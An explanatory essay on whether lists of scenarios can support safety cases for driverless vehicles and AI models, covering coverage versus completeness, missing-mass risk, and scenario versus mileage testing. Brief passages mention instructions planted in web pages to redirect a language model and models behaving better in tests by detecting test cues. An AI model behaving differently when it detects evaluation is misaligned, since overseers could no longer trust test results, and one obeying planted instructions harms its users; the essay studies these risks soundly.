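# Scenario coverage in AI safety cases: can a list of scenarios suffice in an open-ended world?

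## Safety cases, scenarios and open worlds

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The system's developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to put a vehicle on the road. A reviewer checks it, and a regulator or company board then decides. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. Developers of automated vehicles write them too, and researchers, governments and AI companies have taken an interest in them for the most capable AI models.

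Many safety cases rely on a list of scenarios. The developer writes down the situations the system may face, tests it in them, and concludes that if it does well, it will be safe in use. This coverage argument has five premises, one of which is that the list omits nothing that matters. An engineer could check that premise in a closed world. The control software of a lift, for example, deals with a fixed number of floors, buttons and door positions, all of which can be written down. In an open world, such as public roads or the range of things people ask an AI model to do, nobody can list all the relevant situations in advance.

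### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which the case applies. The practice grew out of industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had assured safety by following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to assess their own systems comprehensively. Reviewers of a safety case treat the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise, and a record of following good practices does not count as an argument.

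In a safety case for an imaginary driverless shuttle on a fixed urban route, the claim is that the shuttle will not hit a car that cuts in ahead of it. The evidence consists of brake measurements, a month of traffic recordings from the route, and the logs of 400 staged cut-ins, none of which ended in contact. The argument linking this evidence to the claim is roughly that the recordings show how closely and how fast cars cut in on this route, the staged runs cover those gaps and speeds, and a shuttle that stopped in time in every run will also stop in time in traffic. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or its support inadequate. One defeater here is that the recordings come from a dry June, and a wet road lengthens the stopping distance.

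Buhl and colleagues cite the objection that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Regulators have nonetheless moved towards them. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as "built around a safety-case approach". According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must keep monitoring it after deployment.

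### Scenes, scenarios and four levels of detail

In automated driving, a scene consists of the road and its surroundings, the moving objects, and the relations among them at one moment. A scenario is how the situation develops over a sequence of scenes. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) traces both definitions to earlier work by Ulbrich and colleagues. The main automotive standards now use versions of them.

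The word "scenario" can mean anything from a phrase to a complete set of numbers. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) explains that developers need more than one form because experts who look for hazards early in a project need natural language, while a simulator needs exact values. The paper proposes three levels, functional, logical and concrete. In 2021, Neurohr and colleagues defined a fourth, the abstract scenario, between functional and logical. The cut-in manoeuvre can illustrate all four.

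The functional scenario is a sentence, "A car in the next lane moves in front of the shuttle." People understand it at once, but a computer cannot use it.

An abstract scenario expresses the same idea in a formal language, as a set of constraints. In an example from ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of an industry standard for describing scenarios, an emergency vehicle cuts in from the right on any road with at least two lanes. Software can choose the remaining details, making the vehicle an ambulance in one run and a fire engine in the next.

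A logical scenario names the parameters and gives each a range. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) reduces the cut-in to two parameters at the moment of the lane change: the gap *R* between the vehicles, up to 90 metres, and the rate *Ṙ* at which the gap changes, from −20 to 10 metres per second. A negative rate means the gap is closing.

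A concrete scenario picks one value for each parameter. A demanding example comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. An automated vehicle travelling 30 km/h faster than the car cutting in must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds 0.94 seconds. That corresponds to a gap of about 7.8 metres, so the concrete scenario at the limit is *R* = 7.8 and *Ṙ* = −8.3. For a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, the limit is 1.9 seconds, or nearly 16 metres, because it is based on much gentler braking. A complete concrete scenario would also fix everything else, and ASAM's example even specifies the model and colour of the car.

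Tests always run concrete scenarios, whereas lists mostly contain entries from the higher levels. A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones. ASAM adds that no finite set of logical scenarios can replace an abstract one, because locations, speeds and delays can be combined in infinitely many ways on any map. A developer who reports having "tested cut-ins" therefore tells readers little without also giving the values tested and how they were chosen.

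### Operating conditions, coverage and completeness

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to work. The shuttle's ODD might be its own route, in daylight, without snow, at up to 40 km/h. The ODD doesn't specify how often situations within it occur. The operational profile does, because it is the probability distribution of the situations that a system meets in use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes an ODD as an operational profile without the distribution.

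For a single class of scenario, researchers can estimate such a distribution from recordings. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) used 414,770 recorded cut-ins to estimate how often each combination of gap and speed difference occurs. A profile of the whole ODD is much harder to obtain because it would have to state how common cut-ins are relative to everything else on the road, including events nobody has recorded yet. Zhao and colleagues note that statistical work on failure rates typically covers specific scenarios rather than an entire ODD.

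*Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Coverage is the extent, measured as a percentage, to which a set of tests represents a defined ODD or a defined set of scenarios. Completeness is a yes-or-no property of the list itself, which is complete if it adequately captures every situation relevant to the intended use. What counts as relevant depends partly on the system. For example, radar cannot detect colour, so a list for a function that relies on radar alone can omit the colour of cars and still be complete.

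Suppose the shuttle's engineers list four classes of scenario: a braking car ahead, a cut-in, a crossing pedestrian and a crossing cyclist. They test each class on dry and wet roads, at noon and at dusk. That makes 16 combinations, and after 16 tests coverage is 100%. Then a crate falls off a lorry into the shuttle's lane. The list has no entry for debris, so the 100% score didn't measure how the shuttle would handle the crate. If the engineers now add debris as a fifth class, there are 20 combinations and coverage drops to 80%, though neither the shuttle nor the test results have changed.

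Real lists are longer, but coverage is still measured only against what they include. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes scoring coverage against a taxonomy of 21 driving behaviours. A fleet's logs could earn full marks on all 21 even if the taxonomy left out a behaviour. The European Commission's sample table of objects does include debris, along with animals and shopping carts, but it is only a sample, and manufacturers must generate further scenarios for "reasonably foreseeable critical situations".

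Coverage would not measure risk even if the list of scenarios were complete. Zhao and colleagues point out that after 100% coverage the probability of a crash in a randomly chosen scenario is still unknown, because coverage only records which parts of the scenario space have been tested. Coverage also depends on how the engineers divide continuous quantities into categories. If they had divided "wet" into drizzle, rain and standing water, the same 16 tests would have given lower coverage.

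### Known and unknown hazards

The automotive standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), provides terms for describing what a list of scenarios leaves out. It covers risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits in performance, while the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. For example, a camera can work as designed and still miss a cyclist against a low sun.

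ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them. This gives four areas, shown here with examples for the shuttle.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests have revealed that the shuttle brakes too late for close cut-ins in heavy rain | Tests have confirmed that it copes with cut-ins at wide gaps |
| Unknown | Low sun behind a cyclist blinds the camera, and nobody has found this out | Nobody has thought of a brass band in the road, but the shuttle would stop for it |

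Whether a scenario is hazardous depends partly on the vehicle in it. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian about to step out between parked cars. The scenario becomes hazardous in the standard's sense only if the automated vehicle behaves hazardously in it. The same event can therefore fall in different areas for different vehicles, and a software update can move an event from one area to another without any change on the street.

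The unknown hazardous scenarios, which engineers call area 3, matter most here. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) describes the standard's goal as making this set as small as possible. (SOTIF stands for safety of the intended functionality.) Finding a hazardous scenario in a test is enough to shrink the set, because the scenario is then known and engineers can work on it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the procedure. Developers evaluate known and unknown scenarios separately, look for unknown ones through exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests, and keep checking their estimate of the remaining risk after release. Birkemeyer and colleagues observe that the standard lacks a metric for the size of the hazardous set. The standard suggests 16 methods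 for evaluating residual risk, but manufacturers have no agreed way of showing how much of area 3 is left.

### The counterparts for AI models

Developers of large language models have counterparts to these tools under other names. An evaluation suite is a fixed collection of tasks or prompts with a rule for scoring the results. Each item is in effect a concrete scenario. In a red-team campaign, people or other models search for inputs that make the model behave harmfully, much like the search for unknown hazardous scenarios. A threat model describes who might cause what harm with the system, and by what steps. For instance, a person with no technical training might use the model to break into a water utility's computers. Such a description is a functional scenario, and a developer's set of threat models is a list of scenario classes.

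Buhl and colleagues sketch how a safety case might put these together. The objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities needed to cause such harm, and the evidence includes a risk identification report, an evaluation report and a report by external red-teamers. The case allows for some improvement after release, such as a year of better prompting and supporting software, but it expires if the system improves more than that, and the developer must then write a new one. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not suggest that such a case would be sufficient.

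The operational design domain (ODD) has the weakest counterpart. The shuttle's operator can keep it indoors when it snows, but in the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model in open-ended ways, so the safety case has to cover whatever they type.

### Three ways a world can be open

"Open world" can mean at least three things, and they call for different remedies.

The mildest problem is that known classes of scenario have untested instances. The shuttle's engineers have listed cut-ins and tested 400 of them, but tomorrow a van towing a trailer cuts in at a gap and speed between two of the test values. Similarly, a language model's developer may have checked that the model refuses 200 phrasings of a request for help making a nerve agent, and then a user sends a 201st. Both lists include the right class, but the tested instances may not represent the untested ones. More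 or better-chosen tests within the class can reduce this doubt.

A list can also omit an entire class of scenarios. The European Commission's sample table places traffic signals at intersections, railway crossings and school zones. A lorry carrying traffic lights fits none of these, and an automated vehicle might brake for its cargo. Similarly, the designers of a test suite for a language model might assume that harmful instructions come from the user. Once the model can read web pages, a stranger can plant instructions in one, and adding more user prompts to the suite would not test for that. Sampling more densely within the listed classes does not help, so the developer needs a way to find new classes or estimate how much the missing ones matter.

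Finally, a complete list of scenarios can become out of date when the world changes, for example when a company leaves rental scooters across a city's pavements. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that statistical models with a constant failure rate may stop fitting when the environment changes or the manufacturer updates the software. Adversaries add to the problem, because people who want to misuse a language model look for inputs that its developer did not test, and they share what they find. A language model may also behave better in tests than elsewhere because it responds to cues that set test prompts apart from ordinary use, such as an artificial setting or a dilemma that is too neat. Running more tests of the same design does not solve this, since each new test carries the same cues.

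## The scenario-coverage argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the coverage argument for the shuttle has five premises:

1. Completeness: the list of scenario classes omits nothing that matters on the route.
2. Representativeness: within each class, the cases the engineers tested stand for the ones they didn't test.
3. Weighting: the engineers know how often each class occurs, or can at least put limits on it.
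4. Fidelity: the shuttle behaves in traffic as it behaved in the tests.
5. Stability: all of this stays true for as long as the shuttle is in service.

The conclusion is that, if the shuttle did well in the tests, its risk in service is below the agreed limit. This depends on all five premises, with one exception, which concerns weighting and has a serious drawback. If any premise is false, the shuttle could pass every test and still exceed the limit.

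In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) arrived at similar requirements by going through the testing process step by step. They list 16 considerations that need evidence before scenario tests can support a safety case, including versions of all five premises.

### Splitting the risk into listed and unlisted parts

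A convenient measure of the shuttle's risk is the chance that it fails in one scenario drawn at random from its operational profile. Zhao and colleagues define this failure probability per scenario as the sum of the probabilities of all the concrete scenarios in which the vehicle fails. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor chooses.

Suppose the engineers have listed *n* classes that do not overlap. Every scenario the shuttle meets then belongs either to exactly one of these classes or to none. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of encounters that fall in class *i*, and *f*ᵢ the shuttle's failure rate in that class. The remaining share of encounters, *m*, is the missing mass, and *f*₀ is the failure rate there. The chance of meeting class *i* and failing in it is *p*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ. Since the classes do not overlap, these chances add up:

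failure probability per scenario = (*p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*f*ₙ) + *m f*₀

Zhao and colleagues omit the last term of the sum because they assume that the classes divide up the whole operational design domain. That assumption is the completeness premise, and it amounts to treating *m f*₀ as negligible.

The last term can easily be the largest. Suppose the listed classes account for 99.9% of encounters, and the shuttle fails in one in a million of those. They contribute just under 0.000001 to the total. If the shuttle fails in 5% of the remaining 0.1%, the unlisted part contributes 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, about 50 times as much. The true risk is then roughly one failure in 20,000 encounters, rather than the one in a million estimated from the tests.

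In this example, eliminating every failure in the listed classes would lower the total by only 2%, while halving the missing mass would lower it by almost half. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that *f*₀, the failure rate in unlisted scenarios, is 5%. A shuttle that brakes for any object it cannot identify may cope well with fallen crates and brass bands, and if it failed in only 0.1% of unlisted scenarios, the listed and unlisted parts would be equal. If the engineers know nothing about *f*₀, the only safe assumption is that it equals 1, and the unlisted part could then be a thousand times the listed part. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing mass, *m*, from how often new classes keep turning up, but test results on the listed classes contain no information about it.

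The formula also shows why full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. One passed test in each class gives a score of 100%, but at 95% confidence a single pass is compatible with any failure rate up to 95%. Even if the shuttle's 400 staged cut-ins without contact were a random sample of the cut-ins on its route, they would show only that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 130.

### Where the other premises enter

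Representativeness concerns the step from a handful of tests to a failure rate *f*ᵢ for the whole class. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) points out that time and money do not allow enough tests on proving grounds or in traffic to cover a class. To make up for the missing tests, engineers often assume smoothness, meaning that a slight change in the parameters changes the outcome only slightly. This is plausible for braking. If the shuttle stops with three metres to spare at a closing speed of 30 km/h, it will probably also stop in time at 31 km/h.

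For perception it's much less plausible. Neurohr and colleagues point out that vehicles often process sensor data with machine learning, and that minor changes in the input can cause misclassifications. A shuttle might recognise a white van at one angle of the sun and miss it at a slightly different one. Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that smoothness does not hold in general. They also cite a survey of the field in which they could find no method for assuring it. Dividing a continuous range into steps adds a related problem, because a rare but dangerous combination of values may lie between two steps, where nobody will test it.

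Weighting supplies the *p*ᵢ, which can change the overall failure rate even when the test results stay the same. Suppose the shuttle fails in one in a thousand very close cut-ins and in one in a million of all other scenarios. If very close cut-ins make up one in 10,000 encounters, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 in a million. If they make up one in 100, it is about 11 in a million. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) presents a method for comparing the mix of conditions in a set of test scenarios with the mix in the intended operating domain. Since the true mix is unknown, the method uses Bayesian inference to work with an estimate of it.

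Recordings of human drivers may also misrepresent how often situations occur for an automated vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues report a warning by Putze and colleagues that a continuously automated system can influence the situations it operates in. For instance, other drivers may cut in more often in front of a cautious shuttle that keeps long gaps than in front of a human driver on the same street.

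A developer doesn't need the weights if it can show that the failure rate in every class is below the limit, since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component. But with a limit of one in a million and 95% confidence, this takes about three million failure-free tests in each class, sampled as they would occur in traffic, and these tests still don't account for the missing mass.

The fidelity premise matters because engineers measure many failure rates in simulators. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented figures. A vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The engineers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but they get only 83%. Another 2,000 simulated runs raise their confidence to 91%. They then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in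 2,000 runs, and their confidence just passes 95%. Finally, they run 50,000 scenarios and obtain a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%.

That narrow range applies only to the rate in the simulator. The check showed only that the simulator's rate was within two percentage points of the rate on the road, so the real rate could be nearly 5%. That tolerance might be acceptable for near misses, but it would be useless for crashes at a rate of one in a million. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that when failures are very rare, a small road sample will generally contain none, so a simulator that underestimates crashes could pass the check. The simulator and road estimates can also agree even when the failures behind them are quite different.

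Stability applies to every term. Neurohr and colleagues mention new vehicles, new traffic rules, and the possibility that human drivers may change their habits in response to automated vehicles. Deployment itself would cause this last change, so no recording made beforehand can include it. Neurohr and colleagues therefore regard constant monitoring and an update process as inevitable.

### Finding faults and bounding risk

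People who defend scenario lists can be making a weak claim, that a list helps engineers find and fix faults, or a strong one, that good results on the list put an upper limit on the risk in service. Software engineers have long similarly distinguished debug testing, which aims to find defects, from acceptance testing, which assesses whether a product is good enough to release. Zhao and colleagues explain that debug testing typically ignores the operational profile, while acceptance testing depends on it.

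The weak reading requires very little from the five premises, while the strong reading requires everything in the formula. If the shuttle hits a dummy cyclist on a test track, the engineers have learned something useful even if their list has many gaps and they don't know how common such cyclists are. The test needs enough fidelity for the fault to be real, but a false alarm from a simulator mostly wastes the engineers' time.

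Several proposals clearly use the strong reading. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates risk by multiplying the probability of a crash, its consequences and the exposure to the scenario, then integrating over all scenarios in the operational design domain. This adds severity to the decomposition above, and it is sound if "all scenarios" includes every scenario in the domain. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes a test in which a vehicle that passes every sampled case receives a certificate that it avoids collisions in a stated proportion of cases. Each sampled case counts for a neighbourhood of similar cases, and the neighbourhood is smaller where the risk is higher, so dangerous regions need denser sampling. That is a sensible way to allocate tests, but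 it assumes that each sampled case represents its neighbourhood, and the method generates its cases from scenarios that somebody has already defined.

Other work moves from the weak reading to the strong one. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2020) describes coverage criteria as a practical way to decide which inputs to test and when to stop (V&V is verification and validation). Choosing inputs this way needs only the weak reading, but stopping because coverage is high and then releasing the vehicle assumes that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the strong reading. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022; a different Zhao) observes that "safe enough" in technical work usually means full or sufficient scenario coverage. It suggests that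 the simplest threshold is the number of different tests verified as safe divided by the minimum number the operational design domain requires. That ratio gives every test the same weight, regardless of how often the situation occurs.

### Scenario tests against random driving

Even on the weak reading, it isn't obvious that a list is the best way to find the faults that matter. Zhao and colleagues treat automated driving as a case of an older problem in software testing. Scenario-based testing resembles partition testing, in which testers divide the possible inputs into groups and pick examples from each. Testers hope that failures cluster in some of the groups, so that they can concentrate their effort there. Mile-based testing, which accumulates distance, resembles random testing because the vehicle meets whatever scenarios occur on the road, and meets common ones more often.

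Random testing therefore tends to find the faults that cause the most failures in use. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams's study of large IBM software systems, in which, by their account, over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. In an extreme case, scenario tests might uncover only such bugs, and fixing a thousand of them would prevent no more failures than fixing one bug that causes a failure every five years. A fleet of 5,000 shuttles in constant use would run into each 5,000-year bug about once a year, but that is still a thousand times less often than it would run into the five-year bug.

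To compare the methods, Zhao and colleagues adapt a 1998 model by Frankl and colleagues. In the model, the vehicle has one fault, which makes it fail in a share *q* of the scenarios it meets in operation. If a test triggers the fault, engineers remove it completely and introduce no new ones. The chance that the fault escapes detection in *t* random scenarios is (1 − *q*)ᵗ, so the expected failure probability per scenario after testing is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ. For scenario-based testing, let *d*ᵢ be the chance that one test in class *i* triggers the fault, and *t*ᵢ the number of tests in that class. The chance of escape is the product, over all classes, of (1 − *d*ᵢ) raised to the power *t*ᵢ.

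Suppose first that the fault is equally easy to find in every class, as with a perception error that can occur almost anywhere. Scenario-based testing then does better only if its chance of triggering the fault in one test is greater than *q*, which means the testers must choose scenarios that provoke the fault more often than ordinary traffic does.

The second case is a fault confined to one class. Zhao and colleagues assume that scenario-based testers divide their budget equally among *n* classes, and that within the faulty class both methods are equally likely to hit the fault. Scenario-based testing wins if the class makes up much less than 1/*n* of driving, because the class then gets a larger share of the testing than it would in mile-based testing. Mile-based testing wins if the class makes up much more than 1/*n*, because scenario-based testers spend most of their budget on classes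 without the fault.

The table applies these formulas to a fault that affects one in 10,000 scenarios. Both methods are allowed 10,000 tests, which the scenario-based testers divide equally among 20 classes. The last row extends the model to a fault outside the list.

| Location of the fault | Chance that random testing misses it | Chance that scenario-based testing misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A class that makes up 0.5% of driving | 37% | 0.004% |
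| A class that makes up 50% of driving | 37% | 90% |
| Outside every listed class | 37% | 100% |

Real testers would not divide their budget so mechanically, and real vehicles have many faults, some of which engineers only partly fix. The model is therefore too simple to predict which method will do better for a particular vehicle. But it is a counterexample to the claim that scenario tests are always the more efficient way to improve safety. It also shows that the results depend heavily on the list, since more tests of listed classes never improve the last row.

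Zhao and colleagues do not rule out using scenario tests to estimate risk. Testers can deliberately oversample dangerous cases and then reduce the weight of each result in proportion to the oversampling, a technique called importance sampling. This requires knowing how common the cases are in real traffic, both within each class and across classes. Conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with partial prior knowledge, can reduce the amount of testing, but testers still need to know these frequencies.

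### The mileage problem

The main argument for scenario tests is that showing safety through road driving takes too long. The classic calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In 2013, American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would still have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so automated vehicles would have to drive that far without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

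That is the most favourable case, since it allows no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Showing that the vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Testing for more frequent events takes far less driving. The failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

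Defenders add that most of those miles are uninformative. *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* (2024) argues that scenario tests can focus on critical situations and skip the long uncritical stretches between them. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues warn that a large mileage can be deceptive if a company accumulates it on quiet, familiar highways, and that road tests hardly cover rare and extreme cases. To learn what the shuttle does when a child runs out from behind a bus, an engineer can stage the event with a dummy, since waiting for it to happen on the road would be slow and unethical.

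RAND's lowest figure, 275 million miles, is more attainable now than it was in 2016. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the rate of over 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months. The 8.8 billion miles would still take around 42 years, and the 11 billion more than 50.

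Road statistics now work well for common events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles found 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. But Waymo drove these miles after deciding to put the vehicles on the road, and a company about to launch its first vehicle has no such record. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness through the methods in its safety case.

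The defenders are right that a developer cannot prove a very low death rate before launch through road testing alone, but it doesn't follow that a scenario list can prove it. Betschinske and colleagues report that scenario testing is widely accepted as more effective and efficient than road testing, but has no direct quantitative link to mileage. They also think it is probably impossible to describe scenarios completely enough to cover every real-world influence. They examined ten approaches to reducing road testing, including scenario-based testing, and found none that could fully replace road testing.

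Random driving also has the advantage of including unlisted scenarios at their natural rate, which a list cannot do. For the shuttle that appears to fail in one scenario in a million but really fails in one in 20,000, about 59,000 scenarios drawn at random from its operation would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Such a failure would be strong evidence against the lower figure. If the lower figure were correct, confirming it in the same way would take three million scenarios without a failure.

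## Arguments that a list of driving scenarios is complete

Engineers can argue that a list omits nothing by reasoning about how traffic is put together, but not by running more tests from the list. If every traffic situation consists of a limited set of elements, such as roads, objects, movements and weather, then someone who has all the elements and the rules for combining them can derive every class of situation, including classes nobody has seen. This would support the completeness premise without billions of miles of driving. Caution is warranted, since *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) observes that many approaches to validating automated driving leave crucial parts open, even some that their supporters announced as "the solution".

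### Six layers of a driving scene

Many of these arguments start from the six-layer model, a scheme for describing a road and everything on and around it. The German research project PEGASUS developed it for motorways, and *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to city streets.

| Layer | Contents | Examples |
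|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, signs, potholes |
| 2 | Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, street lamps, bus shelters |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, boulders on the road |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | Moving and parked cars, pedestrians, animals, balls |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Rain, fog, position of the sun, icy roads |
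| 6 | Digital information | State of traffic lights, messages between vehicles |

An object can change layers. A tree belongs to layer 2 while it stands at the roadside, to layer 4 while it is falling, and to layer 3 once it lies in the road.

The model is useful as a prompt. The shuttle's engineers listed a braking car, a cut-in, a pedestrian and a cyclist, all from layer 4, and varied the light and the wetness of the road, which belong to layer 5. If they had gone through the layers in order, they would have noticed that they had nothing in layer 3, and fallen trees and boulders would probably have made them think of the fallen crate.

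But a scheme can have a category for everything and still list very few examples. Scholtes and colleagues describe their own table of examples as incomplete, and its entry for layer 4 ends with "miscellaneous objects". The lorry carrying traffic lights fits into layer 4 even if nobody has thought of it. The model also covers only what is physically observable, independently of any particular road user. It includes fog but not what the fog hides from a given driver. Scholtes and colleagues leave machine perception to future work, so the model includes low sun in layer 5 but has no category for a camera's failure to see a cyclist against it.

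### Deriving classes from an ontology

Engineers need rules for combining the parts into scenario classes. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines which kinds of things exist in a domain and how they can relate to each other. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) presents an ontology for urban traffic, built on top of the six layers. Software can draw conclusions from it. If the ontology defines every tram as a rail vehicle, the software can infer that a recording with a tram in it contains a rail vehicle.

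Suppose the shuttle can go straight, turn left or turn right. Another road user can travel in the same direction, come towards it or cross its path, and can be a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 classes. The engineers remove any that make no sense, and the remaining list is complete by construction because it includes every combination of these properties that makes sense. Software can do this on a larger scale. *Modeling Language for Scenario Development of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) presents a type of diagram that represents many arrangements of cars at once. A solver for logical constraints can then list the individual scenarios.

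The guarantee covers only situations that the vocabulary can describe. None of the 27 classes contains a crate, because the vocabulary has no term for loose objects. A reviewer now has to judge whether the list of properties is complete, rather than the list of classes. This is progress, because three properties with three values each are easier to check than a long catalogue, and the reviewer can see exactly where to object. But people still had to write the list of properties. Westhofen and colleagues also point out that in cities new kinds of things, new properties and new behaviours can emerge quickly and without notice.

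### ISO 34502 and the reasonably foreseeable

ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), known as ISO 34502, starts from the driving task instead of the scene. It defines a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor, meaning a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, explain that the standard derives these factors from the three stages of automated driving. The vehicle must perceive its surroundings, plan a path and control its own motion, and something can disturb each stage:

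- Perception disturbances affect the sensors, as when light reflects off a surface.
- Traffic disturbances come from the shape of the road or from other road users, as in a dangerous cut-in.
- Vehicle-control disturbances make a manoeuvre harder to carry out, as strong wind or a badly distributed load does.

This looks more like a closed list than the six layers do, because an automated vehicle of this design has no fourth stage. Within each category, the standard again combines parts. For traffic disturbances on motorways, it combines three kinds of road (main roadway, merge zone and departure zone), two actions by the automated vehicle (keeping or changing lane) and four by another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating and decelerating), which gives 24 scenarios.

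Reimann and colleagues turned the 24 scenario descriptions into logical formulas and checked them against highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They considered two vehicles to be in danger when the gap between them fell below a safe distance, roughly 50 metres at 100 km/h. They selected the cases in which danger arose after a safe period and checked whether any formula matched each case. They could test only seven of the 24 scenarios because the recordings show only main roadways and the software could handle only two vehicles at a time.

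Read literally, the descriptions missed a significant number of the dangerous cases. The standard treats "deceleration" as a difference in speed, so a car that was braking but not yet slower than the car behind it didn't count. A car that moved into the lane dangerously close behind didn't count either. After Reimann and colleagues relaxed these definitions, the formulas caught over 96% of the cases. That is a good result for such a short list, but they had already worked with the same recordings, so new ones would be a stricter test. The gaps they closed were in the wording of classes the standard already had, which suggests that a table can look exhaustive while its definitions miss ordinary events.

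The standard also limits what its list has to contain. It applies only to limited-access highways and excludes misuse and cybersecurity. Reimann and colleagues describe the resulting set as "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios, in line with the United Nations' aim that automated vehicles should cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable injuries or deaths. The 24 scenarios are based on the assumption that all vehicles behave reasonably, which rules out U-turns and driving backwards.

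This limit makes completeness easier to defend because the list has to cover only reasonably foreseeable scenarios. A regulator can judge whether a competent manufacturer should have foreseen a wrong-way driver by looking at what the industry knew. That is a sensible standard for assigning blame, but the failure probability per scenario includes failures nobody could have foreseen. A list could therefore contain everything reasonably foreseeable and still leave a large missing mass. In addition to its derivation of scenarios, ISO 34502 calls for a complementary analysis that starts from the system itself, and it has an annex on using constrained random testing to find unknown critical scenarios.

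### A structured argument and a trial at four intersections

Glasmacher and colleagues tried to write a step-by-step argument that this kind of list is complete, and knew of no earlier one. They used goal-structured notation, a diagram format in which a top claim branches into subclaims until each branch ends in evidence. Their top claim is that a scenario concept, meaning a set of scenario classes with their definitions and the relations between them, is complete.

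They first divide a journey into pieces, each covering the vehicle's time on one section of road, such as an intersection, a roundabout or a stretch between them. Every part of the road belongs to some section, so no part of the journey should be left out. They then divide the contents of each piece into the six layers and claim that the concept describes each layer adequately. For layer 4, they describe traffic using base scenarios, each involving the vehicle and one other road user, such as a car it is following. They treat more complicated situations as combinations of these scenarios.

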